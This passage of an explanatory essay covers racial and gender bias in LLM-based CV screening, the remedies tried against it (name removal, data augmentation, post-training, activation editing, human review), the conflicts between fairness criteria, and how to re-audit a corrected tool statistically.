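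Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. Companies also got less credit for reducing inequality with an algorithm than for doing so through their employees.

The result may depend on the situation and on what researchers mean by responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed people for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned people more responsibility for present and future duties. This study compared an AI system with a person, whereas Bigman and colleagues also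 asked about the company behind the decision. People could therefore blame an algorithm and still put little blame on its owner.

Both studies used short descriptions of imagined cases, so we can't infer from them how a court would decide a real one. In the United States, judges rather than juries decide disparate-impact claims under Title VII, so public attitudes may have less effect on the verdict. But a firm might face fewer complaints and less pressure from customers if it discriminated through a hiring tool than if its recruiters had produced the same six-point gap.

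## How to correct a biased system and check the correction

The firm now knows about the six-point gap, and somebody has to remove it. Gabbrielle Johnson's four steps lead from an applicant's B name, through a generalisation about B-named people, to her rejection, and they show where people could intervene. The firm can hide the name from the tool, the developer can try to train away the generalisation, and a recruiter can overrule the final decision. None of these remedies requires showing that the tool has beliefs. But blocking one step may leave the others in place, and the bias can then return by another route.

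### Removing names and proxies

The easiest remedy is to replace each name with a number before the CV reaches the model. Any deployer can do this without the developer's help. The firm should keep the names in a separate file, because it will need them to check whether real applicants from the two groups fare differently.

Removing the names makes the auditor's paired test useless, because the two CVs in each pair become identical and the tool can only treat them differently by chance. But real applicants from the two groups still differ in other ways that a model can pick up.

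Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using CVs without names for 100 jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders, which produced 4,000 versions with the same qualifications. The 18 models favoured details associated with Chinese and white men. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the disparities, and sometimes made them worse.

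The models could also identify the groups. Their F1 scores for ethnicity ranged from 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 means that a model found every member of a group and made no false identifications. When Tan and colleagues removed hobbies, volunteering and activities from the CVs, Gemini 3 Flash still identified ethnicity well. When they removed languages too, its score dropped to 0.13. This doesn't show that deleting languages alone would be enough, because entries such as "mosque volunteering" were already gone by then. Deleting all these details would also remove information that some employers need, such as whether an applicant speaks Malay. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less.

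The wording of a CV can reveal gender even after the name is removed. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had five models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple program that counted words could still reliably tell which CVs the models had written for a woman's name, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words for men and women. It was much worse at telling CVs written for Turkish names from those written for German names. An applicant who has a chatbot write her CV may therefore reveal her gender without mentioning it, though the study doesn't show that a hiring tool would use these differences.

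Removing names does not change any belief the system may have about B-named people. Screens at orchestra auditions similarly helped women without changing what juries thought of them.

### Changing the training data

A developer could try to stop the model from learning the generalisation. One method is to filter prejudiced text out of the training data. Another, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of sentences with the groups swapped, so that a sentence about a B-named cleaner also appears with an A name. If the two groups appear equally often in every kind of sentence, the model should be less likely to associate either of them with poor work.

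Swapping words in the training data to reduce bias has to happen before or during training, so it does little for a firm that has already bought a tool. It is also expensive. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, puts the cost of training the most powerful models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Automatic swaps can also produce false sentences, such as one that turns a medieval queen into a king.

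Resnik also explains why filtering can miss a stereotype. A model can connect two words that never appear together if both often appear near a third. Suppose a developer deleted every sentence that linked B names with unemployment. If B names often appeared near the name of a certain district, and that district often appeared in articles about unemployment, the model might still connect the two. The developer would have to find all such chains, and there may be too many to find.

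The data can also be biased because past decisions were biased. Leininger and colleagues describe a CV-screening system that Amazon built from records of mostly male hiring. The system learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among women. The problem was whom the company had hired, so deleting offensive sentences from the data would not have helped.

Changing the training data is the remedy most likely to prevent a biased belief from forming. It is also the hardest to check, because a proper comparison requires training a second model on the old data.

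### Post-training

Developers more often try to correct bias through post-training, which costs much less than training a model again from scratch. Post-training can greatly change what a model says when someone asks about a social group, but it may be less effective at reducing bias that shows only indirectly.

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured implicit and explicit bias on the same stereotypes. In the implicit test on race, a model had to fill two blanks in a sentence like "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad", choosing from ten names, five typical of white people and five of Black people. In the explicit test, the researchers named the groups and asked whether the model agreed with the stereotype. Each score is the proportion of trials with a stereotypical answer. Averaged over six stereotypes, six well-known models scored between 0.50 and 0.79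 on the implicit test and no higher than 0.21 on the explicit test.

To test the effect of post-training, Zhao and colleagues trained two small models (1 and 3 billion parameters) on replies that people had ranked for harmlessness. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias hardly changed. They also found that, before post-training, larger models trained on more data had less explicit bias but more implicit bias. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.03 on the explicit test and about 0.72 on the implicit one.

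Part of this rise may come from the scoring. Two names picked at random from the ten would fit the stereotype 28% of the time, but an unbiased model that always picked one name from each group would fit it 50% of the time. Larger models probably pick one from each group more often. The well-known models' scores for gender and occupation, between 0.73 and 1.00, are too high to explain this way, but all six scored below 0.5 on race. It is also puzzling that the 405-billion-parameter model's explicit score rose from 0.03 before post-training to an average of 0.21 afterward, because post-training is supposed to reduce explicit bias.

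The worry that post-training hides racial bias became widely known through *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models text in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer. When asked openly about African Americans, models trained on human feedback used words like "intelligent" and "ambitious". When dialect was the only clue to the writer's race, the models produced much more negative stereotypes and suggested less prestigious jobs. Human feedback had improved the open answers but not the hidden associations. The models were from 2023 or earlier, so these results are poor evidence about the tools firms use now.

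*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Hofmann worked on, may explain the pattern. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using questions that linked "black" and "white" with guilt, weapons and unpleasant words.

| Test | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
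| Pairs "black" with the negative word (50% would be unbiased) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

"Black" can refer to a race or a colour. Sun and colleagues found that, after post-training, a smaller version of the model represented the word mainly as a colour in these ambiguous prompts. They suggest that this is why the model's safeguards against racism weren't triggered. When they replaced the colour words with names typical of Black and white people, the larger model paired the Black names with the negative word only 38.5% of the time.

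Sun and colleagues then made the smaller model more aware of race by training it on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people. Stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Changing only the early layers of the network worked just as well. After changes to all the layers, or only the late ones, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 3.7% after changes to only the early layers. Sun and colleagues count pairing the colour black with a revolver as racial bias because a reader could plausibly take it that way, though one could object that it isn't.

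These results suggest that post-training works better when a group is obvious than when the model has only an indirect cue. A corrected hiring tool might therefore treat an applicant with a typical B name fairly but mark down someone from the same group whose name doesn't reveal it.

Post-training can also change what a model says without changing what it represents as true. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) found in *Silenced Biases* that models' refusals to answer can hide unfair preferences the models still have. If the hiring tool stops agreeing that B-named applicants are weaker, the auditor still has to check whether the tool expects them to do worse.

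### Editing internal representations

A firm can tell its tool to ignore names, but the network still contains information about the name. Internal editing is meant to neutralise that information while the model runs, without changing its parameters. Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the best-known test of this method on hiring, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

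At each layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks edit these points in four steps:

1. They run the model on invented descriptions of people that indicate one group or the other. At each layer, they calculate the average point for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that leads from one group to the other. They adjust it for how much each number normally varies and give it a length of 1.
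3. They find where the two averages lie along this direction and take the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a real CV, they move every point to the midpoint along this direction and leave its position in all other directions unchanged.

In symbols, if v is the original point, u the direction and b the midpoint, the edited point is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is how far v lies along u.

In a much simplified network, each point has only two numbers, and the first encodes the group. The first number averages 3 for A names and 1 for B names, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an A-named CV at (2.8, 5) and its B-named partner at (1.1, 5) to the same point, (2, 5). If the second number represents work experience, the edit leaves it unchanged. In a real network, experience and group may partly share a direction, in which case the edit would also remove some information about experience.

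Karvonen and Marks first showed that anti-bias instructions were unreliable. With simple prompts, the models they tested treated applicants nearly equally. Adding a description of a real company's culture raised the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps disappeared when these three models reasoned before answering, but returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. The gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

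The edit reduced the gaps in four models with public parameters to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names and differed only in whether the applicant belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The researchers had found the direction using names, so it seems to capture something more general than names. An edit for race would not have reduced the gap if only the colleges' prestige and location had mattered.

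The correction reduced the share of right answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method also requires access to the network's internal activity, so a firm that rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help.

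Later studies by Gao and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues also found that recent models tend to favour Black-coded names and women, but neither group tested Karvonen and Marks's edit. An earlier attempt to remove bias was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan erased information about race from two small models, but this reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompts changed. Karvonen and Marks's own tests were narrower than real recruitment, since they mostly lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white applicants, and men and women.

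An edit along a single direction can also miss information. Suppose half of the A names score 1 on some internal measure and half score 3, while every B name scores 2. The averages are equal, so the method finds no difference to remove, but a simple rule could still tell the groups apart. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a more flexible method that addresses this kind of pattern. It uses short biographies, aiming to erase gender but keep information about profession, and text in African American and standard American English. None of its three benchmarks involves choosing whom to interview.

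In Johnson's terms, the edit blocks the first step, which is the information that this applicant has a B name. The generalisation about B-named people may remain in the parameters, but without that information the model can't apply it to the applicant. If someone switched off the edit, the gap would probably return.

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model more aware of race, which seems to contradict this approach. The two remedies may suit different problems. Hiding race should help if a model treats applicants differently because it recognises their race. But it could also disable a safeguard that works only when the model recognises race, and so make other biases worse. A developer should therefore test an edited model on indirect stereotypes as well as on CVs.

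### Is harmful bias inherent in language models?

Resnik thinks that every remedy of this kind will fall short. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to match the patterns in human text as closely as possible.
2. Those patterns partly reflect people's prejudices, so a model that matches them well will pick up the prejudices too.
3. Nothing in this training separates patterns that are acceptable to use from patterns that are not.
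4. Later corrections have to preserve most of what the model has learned, or they would ruin it.
5. Harmful bias is therefore inevitable in language models as developers now build them.

He illustrates the third premise with the statements that nurses work in healthcare, that they often wear blue at work, and that they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, and the second happens to be true. The third is also true, but it would be wrong to infer from it that a woman in a dress at a party is a nurse. He argues that all three are only patterns of words to a model trained on text.

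To support the fourth premise, Resnik points out that standard training on human feedback limits how far the new model can move from the old one. Without this limit, a model can start producing gibberish that happens to score well. He compares removing bias to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

The third premise may be false. People also write about which assumptions are offensive, and a model could learn from such text that guessing a woman's job from her dress is rude. Resnik admits that he hasn't proved the premise, but he replies, correctly, that good answers to direct questions wouldn't refute it, because a model can give them and still be biased.

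A better reply is to accept the first three premises and question the conclusion. A model can contain a stereotype without using it in a particular decision, just as a recruiter can know what people say about B-named workers and still judge a CV fairly. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in hiring without trying to erase everything their models had learned about race. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. Resnik would expect the bias to reappear in another setting, and the jump from 2 to 11 points after a change of prompt shows that it can. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a general claim that a model is unbiased, but a firm may still be able to close a measured gap in one task.

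Resnik also limits his conclusion to general-purpose models trained on huge, unsystematic collections of text. He suggests building models that separate the stable meaning of a word from what people happen to associate with it, though he doesn't offer a worked-out design.

### Changing the decision process

If the firm can't correct the model, it can leave fewer decisions to it, for example by having a recruiter check its recommendations. The recruiter would have to read the rejected CVs, because those include the B-named applicants who lost an interview. In the auditor's test, the tool rejected 540 B-named and 480 A-named CVs, so checking every rejection would mean reading 1,020 of the 2,000 CVs, about half the work the tool was supposed to save.

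The recruiter could save time by reading only borderline cases. If the 120 pairs with different decisions all came from 240 borderline pairs, as in the earlier example, she would have to read 480 CVs. But she needs a reliable way to identify the borderline cases. If the tool's own estimates are biased, some B-named applicants may look like clear rejections, and she would never read their CVs.

She should also read the CVs without names and before seeing the tool's recommendation. Otherwise she may look for reasons to agree with it, as people in Levy's hiring experiments found reasons to prefer the man. The auditor can then run the paired test on the final decisions, because the recruiter's review could close the gap or, if she is biased, widen it. Review doesn't change the tool's beliefs, so the gap would reopen whenever the recruiter was too busy to check.

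The firm could also stop using the tool, as Amazon did when it found that its system disadvantaged women. This is sensible if nobody can explain or reduce the gap, but people would then make the decisions. Gao and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which US employers called back applicants with White-coded names 50% more often than those with Black-coded names. The gap was only about 3.2 percentage points because employers called back so few people. The tool's gap is six points, but A-named applicants get only 13% more interviews than B-named ones (52% versus 46%). Whether the tool is fairer than those employers therefore depends on whether we compare ratios or percentage points. The firm would learn more by testing its own recruiters with the auditor's CVs.

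### Fairness criteria that conflict

The firm has to decide what a correction should achieve before testing it. The paired test applies one standard, that a name alone should not change a decision. Several other standards apply to real applicants, and a tool may be unable to meet them all.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B would do the job well. These proportions are called base rates. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones for interview.

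| | A group | B group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable applicants interviewed | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| All applicants interviewed | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Share of those interviewed who are suitable | 86% | 73% |

The tool is fair in the sense that equally suitable people have the same chance of an interview. But it interviews fewer B applicants, and only 73% of those it interviews are suitable, compared with 86% in the A group. To raise the B group's figure to 86% while still interviewing 32 suitable B applicants, the tool could interview only about 5 of the 60 unsuitable ones, or 9%. Unsuitable A applicants would then have more than twice the chance of an interview that unsuitable B applicants have. Interviewing 12 more B applicants would give both groups the same number of interviews, but then suitable applicants, unsuitable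 applicants or both would have a better chance if they belonged to the B group.

The conflict follows from a formula. If p is the base rate, t the share of suitable applicants interviewed and f the share of unsuitable ones interviewed, the share of interviewed applicants who are suitable is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool never interviews an unsuitable person. Even a perfect tool would interview 60 people from one group and 40 from the other. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). At the time, people were arguing about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Critics objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high score,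 and defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races.

The firm therefore has to choose, and the right choice depends partly on why the base rates differ. If "suitable" means "got good performance reviews" and managers mark down B-named employees, the figure of 40 is itself a product of bias. None of this excuses the original six-point gap, because a tool can give two otherwise identical CVs the same answer whatever the base rates are.

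### Testing the hiring tool again

Suppose the developer corrects the model and the auditor tests it on 1,000 new pairs. This time, only the A-named CV gets an interview in 48 pairs, and only the B-named CV in 42. The gap is 0.6 points, and McNemar's statistic is (48 − 42)² / 90 = 0.4, far below the usual threshold of 3.84. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

0.6 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(90 − 6²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.6 ± 1.9,

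or from about −1.3 to 2.5 points.

The correction almost certainly helped, since the gap fell by 5.4 points, with an interval from about 2.6 to 8.2. But the result is compatible with anything from a slight bias towards B names to a remaining bias of 2.5 points towards A names. A 2.5-point bias would be larger than the 1.6-point gap among large US employers, and at a firm with 10,000 B-named applicants a year it would mean 250 fewer interviews for them. To narrow the interval for the remaining bias to half a point either side, the auditor would need about 14,000 pairs, assuming the same share got different answers. Sending that many CVs to human employers would be a huge field experiment, but a program can submit them to an AI system fairly easily.

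A larger sample would still test only these names and this kind of CV. If the developer used the auditor's list of names to make the correction, the tool may have learned to treat only those names equally. The auditor should keep some names secret until the final test. She should also include some clearly strong CVs and some clearly weak ones, because a tool that rejected everyone would show no gap.

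Next, she should remove the names and vary indirect cues such as colleges, languages and clubs. If the gap returns, the correction probably depended on names. She should use the firm's real instructions, company description and job adverts, since Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding such details. She should also test for a gender gap, even if the correction was meant for race. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, models that favoured Black-coded names also tended to favour women, so a change that affects one gap may affect the other.

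To check whether the correction changed the tool's beliefs, she can repeat her earlier questions about each applicant's prospects. If the tool still expects B-named applicants to do worse, its low estimates could do harm later, for example if the firm used the same model to set salaries or choose people for promotion.

These results apply to one version of the model. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but no significant gap in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released four months later. An internal edit doesn't carry over to a new model, because the direction that encodes race in one network generally doesn't encode it in another. Whenever the developer replaces the model, someone has to find the direction again and repeat the tests before the tool screens more applicants.
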